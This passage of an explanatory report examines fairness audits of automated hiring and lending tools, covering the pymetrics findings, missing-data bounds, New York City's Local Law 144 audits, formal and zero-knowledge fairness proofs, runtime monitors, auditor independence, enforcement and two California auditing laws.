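The study also examined whether employers that share a vendor reject the same people. Among applicants to exactly four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. The real figures were also clearly above a more careful baseline that allowed for each position's own rejection rate. Among applicants to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, but that is only about 20 of 522 people.

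One cause is that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one poor session could count against an applicant at several companies. Another is that 42 models served positions at more than one company, so an applicant to two positions that shared a model received the same score for both.

The researchers also asked pymetrics to run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants, and obtained results for 939 people. Each of them passed at least 52 models. But applicants who applied to a realistic range of jobs would have needed about 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

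For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and found that the rate of total rejection was about what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the designers of that experiment made the CVs equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers without a shared tool would tend to reject some of the same people. The pymetrics results show that rejections were correlated across employers, but not how much of that correlation was unfair.

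A vendor's models could select every group at the same rate while repeatedly rejecting the same individuals within each group. An impact ratio cannot detect this. Detecting it requires tracking applicants across employers, and usually only the vendor has the data to do that.

### Why earlier audits had been reassuring

Buyers had good reason to think these tools were safe. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) wrote that it removes bias from each of its algorithms and checks them frequently once real applicants are using them. Its researchers had earlier analysed 60 models that screened about 400,000 candidates, and reported an average impact ratio of 0.93 for Black compared with White applicants. But an average can hide a gap, as pooling can. The ratios had a standard deviation of 0.10, so some models may well have been below 0.8.

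The company, pymetrics, had also paid for an outside audit. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team from Northeastern University examined its software in the summer of 2020. To protect the auditors' independence, pymetrics paid the university rather than the auditors, and did so before seeing the results. The auditors published the contract and kept the right to report any problem they found, after giving the company 30 days to fix it. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, though the paper states that they did not write or change the audit's methods or results.

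The team set out five questions:

- Does the software apply the four-fifths rule correctly before a model goes into use?
- Do the models use race or sex as an input?
- Could a client get a biased model past the checks by supplying manipulated data?
- Do safeguards exist against mistakes or misconduct by the company's own staff?
- Does the way the software prepares its data make the fairness test misleading?

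The answers were mostly good. The software applied the rule correctly, and the models did not use race or sex. The auditors manipulated the training data to try to produce biased models, and the software flagged every one. A data scientist could have put an unchecked model into use, but company procedure required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a colleague.

On the last question, the auditors found that some groups had more missing game results than others. The software filled these gaps with the median result for all players, which might not suit every group. When the auditors filled the gaps in several other ways and reran the fairness test, the model still passed at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile. This check is worth copying in other audits because it shows whether a result depends on one technical choice.

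Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, within limits they listed in detail. They examined how the company tested models before use, but not its later checks on models in use, combinations of race and sex, or whether the games predict performance at work. The test before use relied on more than 10,000 earlier players, with equal numbers from each group. Applicants for a particular job can be very different from those players, so a model could pass this test and still have adverse impact when used on real applicants.

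The two sets of findings are compatible because the audit established that pymetrics ran the test it said it ran, while the later study measured what happened to applicants. But few buyers read the list of exclusions. Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring* reports that Frida Polli of pymetrics said the audit's purpose was to ensure that the tests did not produce a disparate impact by race or gender, which is much broader than what the auditors checked.

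Sarah Bana, a co-author of the 2026 study, told HR Dive that she had expected the company's algorithms to be an example of best practice. People who read that a product has been audited, she said, "tend to take that finding at face value". She advises employers to check each position regularly and to let a random subset of applicants past the tool to see how they do. The random subset would also give an employer evidence, which the study lacked, on whether the people the tool rejects could have done the job. Lichtenberg reports that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

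### Setting bounds on missing data

Most audits lack the race or sex of some applicants. Leaving these people out amounts to assuming that they are like everyone else. A more cautious method is to work out how much including them could change the result.

Gerchick and colleagues do this by supposing that everyone whose group is unknown belongs to the group in question. If that group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected k, and x people are unknown, its true selection rate must lie between two limits:

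k/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (k + x)/(n + x)

The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected all the unknown people, and the upper limit that it selected them all. Suppose a tool selected 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. The reported impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. With the men's rate held at 0.5, the limits are:

- Lowest: 40/150 = 0.27, which gives a ratio of 0.53.
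- Highest: 90/150 = 0.60, which gives a ratio of 1.2.

At a ratio of 1.2, women would be selected more often than men, and men's impact ratio would be 0.83. The reported 0.8 is therefore consistent with either serious adverse impact against women or none.

These are extreme cases, because the 50 people are unlikely to all be women. If half of them are, the range narrows to between 0.64 and 1.04. The auditor can also use the results of the unknown applicants, because an employer normally knows whether it selected someone even if it does not know their sex. Suppose the tool selected 20 of the 50. In the worst case for women, the 30 it rejected were all women and the 20 it selected were all men. Keeping the men's rate at 0.5 for simplicity, the women's rate would be 40/130 and the ratio 0.62. In the best case, the 20 selected were all women and the 30 rejected were all men, and the ratio would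 be 60/120 divided by 0.5, or 1.0. The range of 0.62 to 1.0 is much narrower than 0.53 to 1.2, and the auditor does not have to guess how many of the unknown applicants are women.

### What published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports by at least 11 auditors. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together.

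That does not mean that half the tools discriminate, because a low ratio can occur by chance. An audit that covers seven racial groups, two sexes and every combination of them can contain more than 20 ratios, some of them for very small groups. Most of the ratios were above 0.8. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group had a rate less than four-fifths of the White rate, and the rest had no clear pattern. Significance tests would help separate real gaps from chance, but the law requires only the rates and ratios.

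Missing data could change many of the results. Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and several audits had more applicants with missing data than without. Where the researchers could calculate limits for the impact ratios, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. This fell to 28% when they assumed that applicants with missing data were split between groups in the same proportions as the other applicants. They doubt that assumption, because some groups may be less willing than others to give their race or sex.

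Of the 44 reports, 75% used records of real applicants, 16% used test data, and the rest did not make clear which. The law allows test data when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. But at least one auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores differ between groups only by chance, so such an audit provides no information about the tool. In another audit, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

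Pooling was also a problem here, because the law lets auditors combine records from several employers and several kinds of job. Reports for JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue had some identical figures, probably because they drew on the same analysis. An applicant reading such a report cannot tell how much of it concerns the employer they are applying to. Bommasani and colleagues particularly criticise the city's guidance, because its example appears to merge all the data before calculating the ratios.

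The arithmetic in the audits was also unreliable. The law requires auditors to calculate impact ratios by dividing each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that did. Most of these came from one auditor's way of combining results. In some tables, the selection rate did not match the numbers of people selected and assessed listed beside it.

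Companies made strong claims despite these weaknesses. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". Another audit used only test data and marked every result green. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when data on race or sex was missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

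### Writing the report

A reader should be able to repeat the calculation from the audit report. For every job and group, the report should give the number of people assessed, the number selected and the ratio. It should also give the version of the tool, the cut-off, the dates of the data, and how much of the data came from the employer concerned. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the New York audits. They also recommend naming who in the organisation reviewed the results and explaining how the organisation decides what to change.

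The conclusion should be no stronger than the data. Suppose, as in the missing-data example, the bank's screener selected 40 of 100 women, 50 of 100 men and 20 of 50 people whose sex is unknown. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is exactly 0.8, so the tool just meets the four-fifths rule. But z is only 1.4, and the ratio could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.0. Although the bank could truthfully announce that the tool met the standard, a more honest report would call the result inconclusive and recommend that the bank find out why a fifth of its applicants did not answer the survey, then repeat the audit with more people.

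## Proving that a model meets a fairness condition

A fairness audit measures how a system treated the people who applied, while a proof also covers people it has not yet assessed. The proof may cover everyone who could be drawn from a specified population, or every input within a stated range. An organisation can therefore have a proof before launch, when it has no real results to audit.

However, a proof depends on more assumptions. Comparing groups requires a mathematical description of the people who will apply, and the result holds only for the exact model and cut-off in the proof.

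### Formal verification

*Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) introduced FairSquare, an early tool for proving that a decision-making program meets a fairness condition. Its inputs are the program, the condition, and a population model, which is a small program that generates imaginary people in realistic proportions.

In their main example, an employer hires anyone from a top-five college, and anyone else with enough work experience for their college's rank. The hiring program never uses ethnicity. In the population model, however, members of a minority attend colleges ranked five places lower. The condition is that the minority's hiring rate must be more than 90% of everyone else's. FairSquare tests this in three steps:

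1. It translates both programs into logical formulas. Each applicant has an ethnicity, a college rank and a number of years of experience, so the applicants who get hired form a region in three-dimensional space.
2. It fills that region with boxes that do not overlap. The population model gives the probability that an applicant falls inside each box, and the sum is a minimum for the hiring rate. Filling the region of rejected applicants gives a maximum.
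3. It adds boxes until the ratio of the two hiring rates must be above 0.9, which proves the condition, or below 0.9, which disproves it.

The employer's rule failed. When the researchers gave experience five times as much weight, FairSquare proved that the new rule passed.

The answer is certain if the population model is right, but the method works only for tiny models. FairSquare solved 32 of 39 test problems within the time limit. It solved none of the problems involving a neural network (a model built from layers of simple units) with three inputs and two internal units. The answers also depended on the population model. For example, one small decision tree met the fairness condition when the researchers assumed that people's characteristics were unrelated, but failed it under both models in which they were correlated.

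Individual fairness, the requirement that similar people get similar results, can be proved without a population model. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) distinguishes local proofs, which often cover the area around particular inputs, from global proofs, which cover every possible input. One common technique passes a range of values through the network and calculates lower and upper bounds on the resulting score. Suppose the cut-off is 0.60 and an applicant scores 0.70. If the lower bound is 0.63 when sex and small changes to other inputs are allowed to vary together, the decision is proved fair in this sense. If the lower bound is 0.55, the result is inconclusive, because the true minimum may still be above 0.60.

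This kind of proof can miss discrimination by proxy, just as a name-change test can. *Correct-By-Construction* points out that verification also does not repair a model that fails.

### Sampling with a guarantee

Larger models need a method that does not depend on their internal structure. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VeriFair, which draws people at random from a population model, runs the decision model on them and counts the results. It stops when the margin of error is small enough to show whether the condition holds. The answer could be wrong, but the user sets the maximum probability of error in advance.

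The simplest version of the guarantee is Hoeffding's inequality. If a model's true selection rate for a group is μ, and its rate among n randomly drawn members is μ̂, then for any margin ε:

P(|μ̂ − μ| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − 2e^(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence, the last term must be 0.05. With a margin of 2 percentage points, this gives:

n = ln(2/0.05)/(2 × 0.02²) = 3.689/0.0008 ≈ 4,612

The same number works for any size of model or population. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any selection rate and any sample size, whereas the usual survey formula, which gives about 2,400, relies on an approximation. Halving the margin requires four times as many people. The sample grows more slowly with the level of certainty. Cutting the chance of error from one in 20 to one in 10 billion takes 29,649 people, about six times as many.

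A fairness condition involves at least two groups. To be 95% sure that the measured rates for two groups are both within 2 points of the true rates, the tester can allow each a 2.5% chance of error, which requires 5,478 people per group. If the model selects 50% of the men and 45% of the women in the sample, the true impact ratio is between 43/52 and 47/48, or 0.83 and 0.98, so the model meets the four-fifths rule with 95% confidence. If it selects 42% of the women, the range is 0.77 to 0.92, which includes 0.8, so the tester needs a larger sample.

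Testers cannot keep adding people and stop as soon as the result looks good, because each extra check raises the probability that a model passes by chance. VeriFair uses a stricter formula that remains valid whenever the tester stops. With 4,612 people and 95% confidence, its margin is 3.6 points, compared with 2 points when the sample size is fixed in advance.

In the largest test, the decision model and population model together had about 16 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The task was to recognise sketches of dogs equally well whether or not the artist was American. VeriFair needed 28,000 samples and about ten minutes, with a one-in-10-billion chance of error. It took far longer when the fairness threshold was close to the true ratio between the groups, which was about 0.59. With the threshold at 0.60 and a looser limit on error, VeriFair took 84 hours, and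 with the threshold at 0.59 it had not reached a result after 96 hours.

### Zero-knowledge proofs for secret models

Companies often treat a model's parameters as trade secrets. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that its model passes a test without revealing the parameters.

1. The company makes a commitment. It puts the parameters and a random number through a function that produces a code, and publishes the code. Nobody can work out the model from the code, and the company cannot feasibly find a second model that matches it.
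2. The company runs the test and produces the proof. To do this, its software turns the calculation into equations that hold only if every step is correct.
3. The auditor's software checks the equations, typically at random points where a false step would almost certainly show. The values it sees are masked, so the auditor learns little more than that the result is true.

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) used this method to give each customer a personal certificate. The certificate proves that the model would have made the same decision if, for example, the customer's sex had been different, even with small changes to their other details. The method worked for very small networks.

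Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, judged that no earlier zero-knowledge fairness proof was fit for real use. Their system checks fairness between groups and continues to do so after launch. The company first proves that, on data it has chosen, the gap in selection rates is below a public limit. Each customer then sends the auditor a commitment to their own query and the answer they received. Later, the company proves that the model it committed to produced nearly all of these answers and that the gap stayed within the limit. This catches a company that shows the auditor one model and uses another.

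OATH's guarantee assumes that customers give true information, that nobody creates fake customers, and that the company, customers and auditor do not collude. The first stage gives each group its own cut-off. US law forbids employers from setting different cut-offs by race or sex in employment tests, so a hiring tool could not use OATH as designed.

Proving every answer separately is slow. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, avoid it by calculating a limit on the gap from the model's parameters and summary statistics about the population. For logistic regression, a simple scoring model, the formula with one input is:

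limit = 0.25 × |wδ| + 0.5 × |w|Δ

Here w is the input's weight, δ is the difference between the two groups' averages, and Δ is the largest distance between any person's value and their group's average. If w = 2, δ = 0.1 and Δ = 3, the limit is 0.05 + 3, or 3.05. But a gap between two selection rates cannot exceed 1, so every possible gap falls within this limit.

The same problem appeared in the experiments. Two neural networks trained to predict income had actual gaps of 9.5 and 0.7 percentage points, but their limits were almost the same, at 57 and 55. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the limit as a score for comparing models of the same design. FairZK is impressively fast, but a company that published such a score would not have proved that its selection rates are close.

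Two systems from August 2026 show the current state of the field. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, which proves robustness and fairness properties. Its published speed is for local robustness, meaning that small changes to one input do not change the prediction. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) proved the gap in predicted approvals between groups on real US mortgage applications. The result was within 0.3 percentage points of the true figure for the data set aside for testing.

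| System | What it proves | Size of model or data | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof (Yadav and colleagues) | One person's decision does not depend on a protected characteristic | Networks with two small internal layers, of at most eight units each | 1.2 minutes per person on German credit data |
| OATH (Franzese and colleagues) | The gap between groups is below a limit | 42.5 million parameters | 9.7 seconds per query, on average |
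| FairZK (Zhang and colleagues) | A fairness score | 47 million parameters | 5.7 minutes |
| PANDA (Zhong and colleagues) | Local robustness | 2.9 million parameters | 5 minutes, plus 10 seconds to check |
| ZK-SR117 (Uddin and colleagues) | The gap between groups in a sample | 32,768 applications, in 32 batches | Under 4 seconds per batch |

Language models are much larger. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that took 15 minutes to prove one answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving the 4,612 answers needed for one group's selection rate would take 48 days.

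Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, warn that a fairness proof based on data the provider already knows may not hold for new people, so the test data must be independent of the model and its training data.

### Monitors that check fairness during use

A proof made before launch can become irrelevant if the mix of applicants changes. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) notes that researchers have traditionally evaluated fairness once, on a fixed dataset, although real systems make decisions one after another in changing conditions. A runtime monitor reads each decision as the system makes it, updates its estimate of each group's rate, and can raise an alarm when the gap between groups exceeds a limit.

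Monitoring a system for fairness is easier than proving that it is fair. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) explains that monitoring covers only the decisions the system has actually made, with a margin of error, whereas a proof must cover every series of decisions it could make. Monitoring also doesn't require knowing how the system works. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, argue that this makes monitors suitable for trusted outside watchdogs.

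Monitoring suits large models because verifying realistic systems in advance is often infeasible, according to Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025) in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*. In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) present the newest tool, which they designed for high-stakes decisions such as lending and hiring. Its specification language lets users write fairness conditions concisely. They also suggest that monitoring could help provide the human oversight that the EU AI Act requires, though someone would still need to act on the alarms.

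Small organisations may wait a long time before they have enough data to show that a tool is unfair. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 36% of women, an impact ratio of 0.72. After 500 applicants of each sex, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.52 to 0.98 for the ratio. After 5,000 of each, the interval is 0.65 to just under 0.80, which is enough to show a breach of the four-fifths rule. A monitor that checks after every decision would need even more data, and the tool would keep rejecting women at a higher rate than men while that data was collected.

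Some systems also change decisions to keep the gap within the limit, which Cano and colleagues call enforcement. An employer that changed individual hiring decisions because of race or sex could be breaking discrimination law.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof that a model meets a fairness condition cannot show that the condition was the right one, and the real population may differ from the one assumed in the proof. In an example from Bastani and colleagues, an employer makes an offer to anyone from a top-five college or with more than five years' experience. The men in the population model average 15 years of experience and the women 10. The rule selects about 98% of men and 84% of women, an impact ratio of 0.86. If the women who actually apply average eight years, with the same spread, the ratio falls to 0.75 and the rule fails the four-fifths test, even though the proof is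 still valid for the original population.

Errors in the data cause a similar problem. Uddin and colleagues found that their software had read a placeholder code in the mortgage records as a real number, which distorted the fairness figure. A company can use cryptography to prove that it did the calculation correctly on the data it committed to, but not that the data made sense.

People may also use the output differently from how the proof assumes, for example by interviewing only the top 10% of applicants when the proof covers interviewing everyone who scores above the median.

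### Who uses these proofs

Fairness proofs remain mostly a research technology. Uddin and colleagues describe US bank supervision as an exchange of documents in which banks send examiners validation reports and sometimes the model and data. They write that companies wanting to prove compliance without revealing data mainly use secure hardware, which runs the test in a protected part of a chip and certifies that it did so. This is faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but the examiner has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken such protections. A fairness proof also would not replace the bias audit that New York City requires for hiring tools.

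Sampling is the practical choice for most buyers. If a vendor lets an auditor run several thousand test applicants through its tool, the auditor can get a statistical guarantee without seeing the model's parameters. A cryptographic commitment is useful when the buyer also needs evidence that the vendor uses the same model on real applicants.

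## Making audits independent and enforceable

A statistical guarantee or cryptographic proof can show that someone calculated a fairness figure correctly, but it cannot make a company commission an audit, hand over the right records or act on a bad result. Whether a company does these things depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, and whether anyone enforces the rules.

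### Who audits and who pays

An internal auditor knows the organisation's systems and can get a problem fixed before launch. But managers who want to use a system may also decide the auditor's pay and promotion, and they can keep an unfavourable report to themselves. Internal audits therefore suit frequent checks, provided the results go to the board or a risk officer as well as to the system's owner.

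An outside auditor has less to fear from those managers but still depends on the client for the fee and the next contract. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 people involved in New York City's bias audits, cites research from other fields that found independent third parties tended to produce better audits than internal teams or contracted assessors. The interviewees disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor. The city's law requires only a report from auditors, so those who want to reduce discrimination must do so through other services, such as consulting. An auditor who sells both has more business to lose by upsetting the client.

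A public auditor, such as a regulator, does not need the company's goodwill and may have legal power to demand records. Some regulators in Australia and the Netherlands can already audit algorithms. Staff shortages usually limit public audits, because a few specialists cannot test thousands of tools every year.

Companies can remove the most obvious incentive for leniency by paying outside auditors a fee that does not depend on the result, as pymetrics did, but the auditors may still want repeat business. A regulator can remove that incentive too by assigning auditors and paying them from a fund to which companies contribute. Duflo and colleagues tested this approach on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, in an experiment published in 2013. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported pollution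 more truthfully than those the factories chose and paid themselves, and the factories then polluted less. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on AI audits, whose results are harder to check than a pollution reading because the checker needs access to the same data.

### What the auditor can see

More access lets an auditor answer more questions, but it also exposes more personal data and trade secrets.

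| Access | What the auditor can do | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Submit test applications and compare the answers | How the tool treats real applicants |
| Records of real decisions | Calculate selection rates and see how much data is missing | Which input causes a gap |
| The model, its inputs and its past versions | Look for proxies, rerun old decisions and test changes | What staff do with the output |

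Even full access to the model does not show how recruiters use a score, so the auditor also needs to interview recruiters and look at the final decisions.

In New York, *Auditing Work* found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. Part of the problem is that Local Law 144, the city's law on automated hiring tools, places its duties on employers, but most employers rent their tools. The vendor holds the model and its training data, and may be outside the city's jurisdiction. An employer can solve this by writing access rights into its contract with the vendor, but a small firm has little power to insist on them. A lawmaker with wider jurisdiction could place the duty on the vendor directly.

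### What to publish, and what a bad result should trigger

Publishing an audit lets outsiders check it but can also give applicants evidence for a lawsuit. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), a study of how employers responded to Local Law 144, puts the theoretical maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost far more. An employer that suspects its tool has a problem may therefore prefer not to audit it, or to audit it without publishing the results.

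One option is a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability over what it discloses. Neither New York City nor the federal government has offered one for these audits. A safe harbour would encourage honest testing, but people whom the tool had wrongly rejected could lose useful evidence. Another option is for companies to send the full report to a regulator and publish only the main figures. Outsiders could then see the results for each group without seeing the model, and the regulator could check the calculations. The city has no central register of audits, so anyone comparing them must search employers' websites one at a time.

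Someone also has to decide in advance what happens when the figures are bad. In that case, Local Law 144 requires employers only to publish them. A more sensible rule would give the employer a fixed period to explain or fix the gap between groups, and require it to suspend the tool if it did neither. An automatic ban on tools with an impact ratio below 0.8 would be too crude, because a low ratio does not prove discrimination.

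### How a company can pass and remain unfair

A company does not have to falsify anything to get a misleading result. It only needs to control choices that the auditor should make.

A company that chooses which data are audited can influence the result. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 38% of women in the long run, an impact ratio of 0.76, and that 200 men and 200 women apply each quarter. In any quarter, there is about a one-in-three chance of a passing ratio of 0.8 or higher. Over four quarters, the chance of at least one pass is about 80%, so a company that can pick its quarter after seeing the figures will usually find one that passes. The audit period should therefore be fixed beforehand and include every decision since the last audit. A company that commissions several audits should have to disclose all of them.

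An employer could also influence the result through the audit's scope. It could audit the tool that scores CVs but not the software that decides who sees the job advertisement, or combine many jobs so that gaps between groups cancel out. A regulator can prevent this by defining the scope according to what the software does to applicants, and by requiring separate results for each hiring stage and for each job with enough applicants.

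Explanations can mislead too. Suppose a lender's model decides 1,000 applications, and the lender explains it with a simple rule based on income that gives the same answer in 950 of them. In the other 50, the model refused people with sufficient income because of their postcode. The explanation is 95% accurate but omits the factor most likely to be discriminatory. Researchers call this fairwashing. An auditor should test the model itself, for example by changing only the postcode, and check whether the cases the explanation gets wrong are concentrated in one group.

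A company can change the model after the audit. Version records and unannounced tests on live decisions make such changes harder to hide, and the cryptographic commitments used in zero-knowledge proofs can show whether the model is still the one that was audited.

### Why 18 audit reports from 391 employers do not prove a violation

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools, so it has the longest record of how such a mandate works. About five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators working with Wright and colleagues acted as job seekers and searched for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool (3%).

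It would be easy to conclude that the other employers were breaking the law, but Wright and colleagues do not. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it heavily enough, and each employer judges that for itself, so two companies can use the same product and only one of them may need an audit. An employer with no visible report might be in any of these positions:

- It does not use an automated tool.
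- It uses one but has never heard of the law.
- It has decided that its tool falls outside the law.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit but has decided not to publish it.
- It sends candidates the notice by email or post, which the law allows.
- It has published the documents somewhere hard to find.

Some employers that do not visibly comply are still acting lawfully, but an outsider cannot tell them from those breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". It prevents them from calculating how many employers break the law, though they can count those that visibly comply.

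The city narrowed the definition that causes this difficulty while writing its rules. *Auditing Work* attributes the change to industry lobbying and finds that most companies considered their tools exempt. A later search by Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

Selective publication may also distort the published results. Nearly all the audits in Wright and colleagues' small, early sample reported ratios above 0.8, perhaps because employers with worse results kept them private.

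Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided the tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing the law. This may be an effect of the law, and counting audits can't measure it. Whether applicants benefited depends on how fairly those employers' recruiters choose people without software, which no law requires employers to audit.

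### What the State Comptroller's auditors found

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The auditors called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consultancy that advises employers on the bias audits that the law requires.

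DCWP received very few complaints, but their number is a poor measure of how many employers comply. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page invites people to report a missing audit, summary or notice. A candidate who never received a notice may not know that the employer used a tool.

The agency had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. Because the agency's review covered only companies that had published something, it could not detect employers that had ignored the law entirely.

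DCWP had written an enforcement workbook and arranged for technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but according to DLA Piper it used neither when deciding whether companies had broken the law. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give the agency no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

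DCWP agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, staff training and closer reviews of audits. But it declined to research why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the auditors had identified. It said it had limited resources and no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The argument about resources is reasonable, but the lack of evidence means little because the agency had hardly looked for any.

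### What the city has done since

WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the agency's budget and staff, and that it has a new Research and Analytics Division. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decision-making one of his early priorities. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. In autumn 2026 Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

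New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. Neither the study nor the extra staff changes which tools need an audit. Applicants will benefit from the larger budget only if DCWP uses some of it to find employers that have published nothing.

*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes a Connecticut law, effective from October 2027, that draws on New York's but requires employers to give notice instead of commissioning audits. Connecticut courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in a discrimination case, so employers have a reason to test even though they don't have to publish the results.

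### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 sets up a voluntary assessment system, and AB 1405 regulates auditors.

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate expert auditors as "independent verification organisations" and must publish the criteria by 1 January 2028. According to the enacted text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) page, the agency must consider an applicant's technical expertise, risk assessment methods, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. A designated organisation may accept payment at market rates from a company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result. Each organisation must report every year on its methods, governance and funding. The law does not require it to publish its findings about particular companies.

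No company has to hire one of these organisations. If someone sues a company over harm caused by an AI system, an earlier audit under a recognised standard is relevant but does not settle the case.

Earlier drafts of the bill offered companies much more. One, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), would have given them civil immunity for harms caused by certified AI. Another, summarised on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) page, would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. A later draft would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The legislature dropped all three ideas. Immunity would have made certificates very valuable, giving companies a strong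 reason to seek out the most lenient certifier. Without it, few companies may volunteer for certification, and those with the worst systems may not be among them.

AB 1405 is compulsory for auditors but not for the companies they audit. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency. The text on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) page defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an organisation needs to comply with state law. The law may therefore not cover a bias test that a company commissions by choice, or an audit done only to meet New York City's rules.

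Registered auditors must meet several conditions:

- They may not audit their own work or have a relationship with the company that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.
- They may not assign someone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months.
- Their report must describe the audit's limits, including any material gaps in the evidence or access they received.
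- They must keep the report and supporting evidence for at least ten years.
- They may not punish employees who report misconduct to the authorities.

The requirement to disclose gaps in access addresses one of the main problems in New York, since auditors must report any records that the company withheld. But the report goes to the audited company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. The rule on changing jobs is also weaker than in earlier drafts, which barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job there while they are working on the audit.

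Members of the public can report misconduct to the agency, which may investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the state's attorney general. Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on independence and reporting by following their profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy handles cases against them.

Supporters see independent assessment as a way to make AI safer while the federal government does little. Senator Jerry McNerney's office, which promoted SB 813, says the bill carries out a main recommendation of the governor's expert panel on AI. The Business Software Alliance, a software industry group, raised concerns about a 2025 draft of AB 1405, saying that the auditing industry is still developing and that audits are expensive, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

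The agency estimated that the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year under an earlier draft of the bill (Senate Appropriations Committee, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2025). If fees from 100 registered auditors covered the lower figure, each would pay $50,000 a year, which could shut out small firms and universities.

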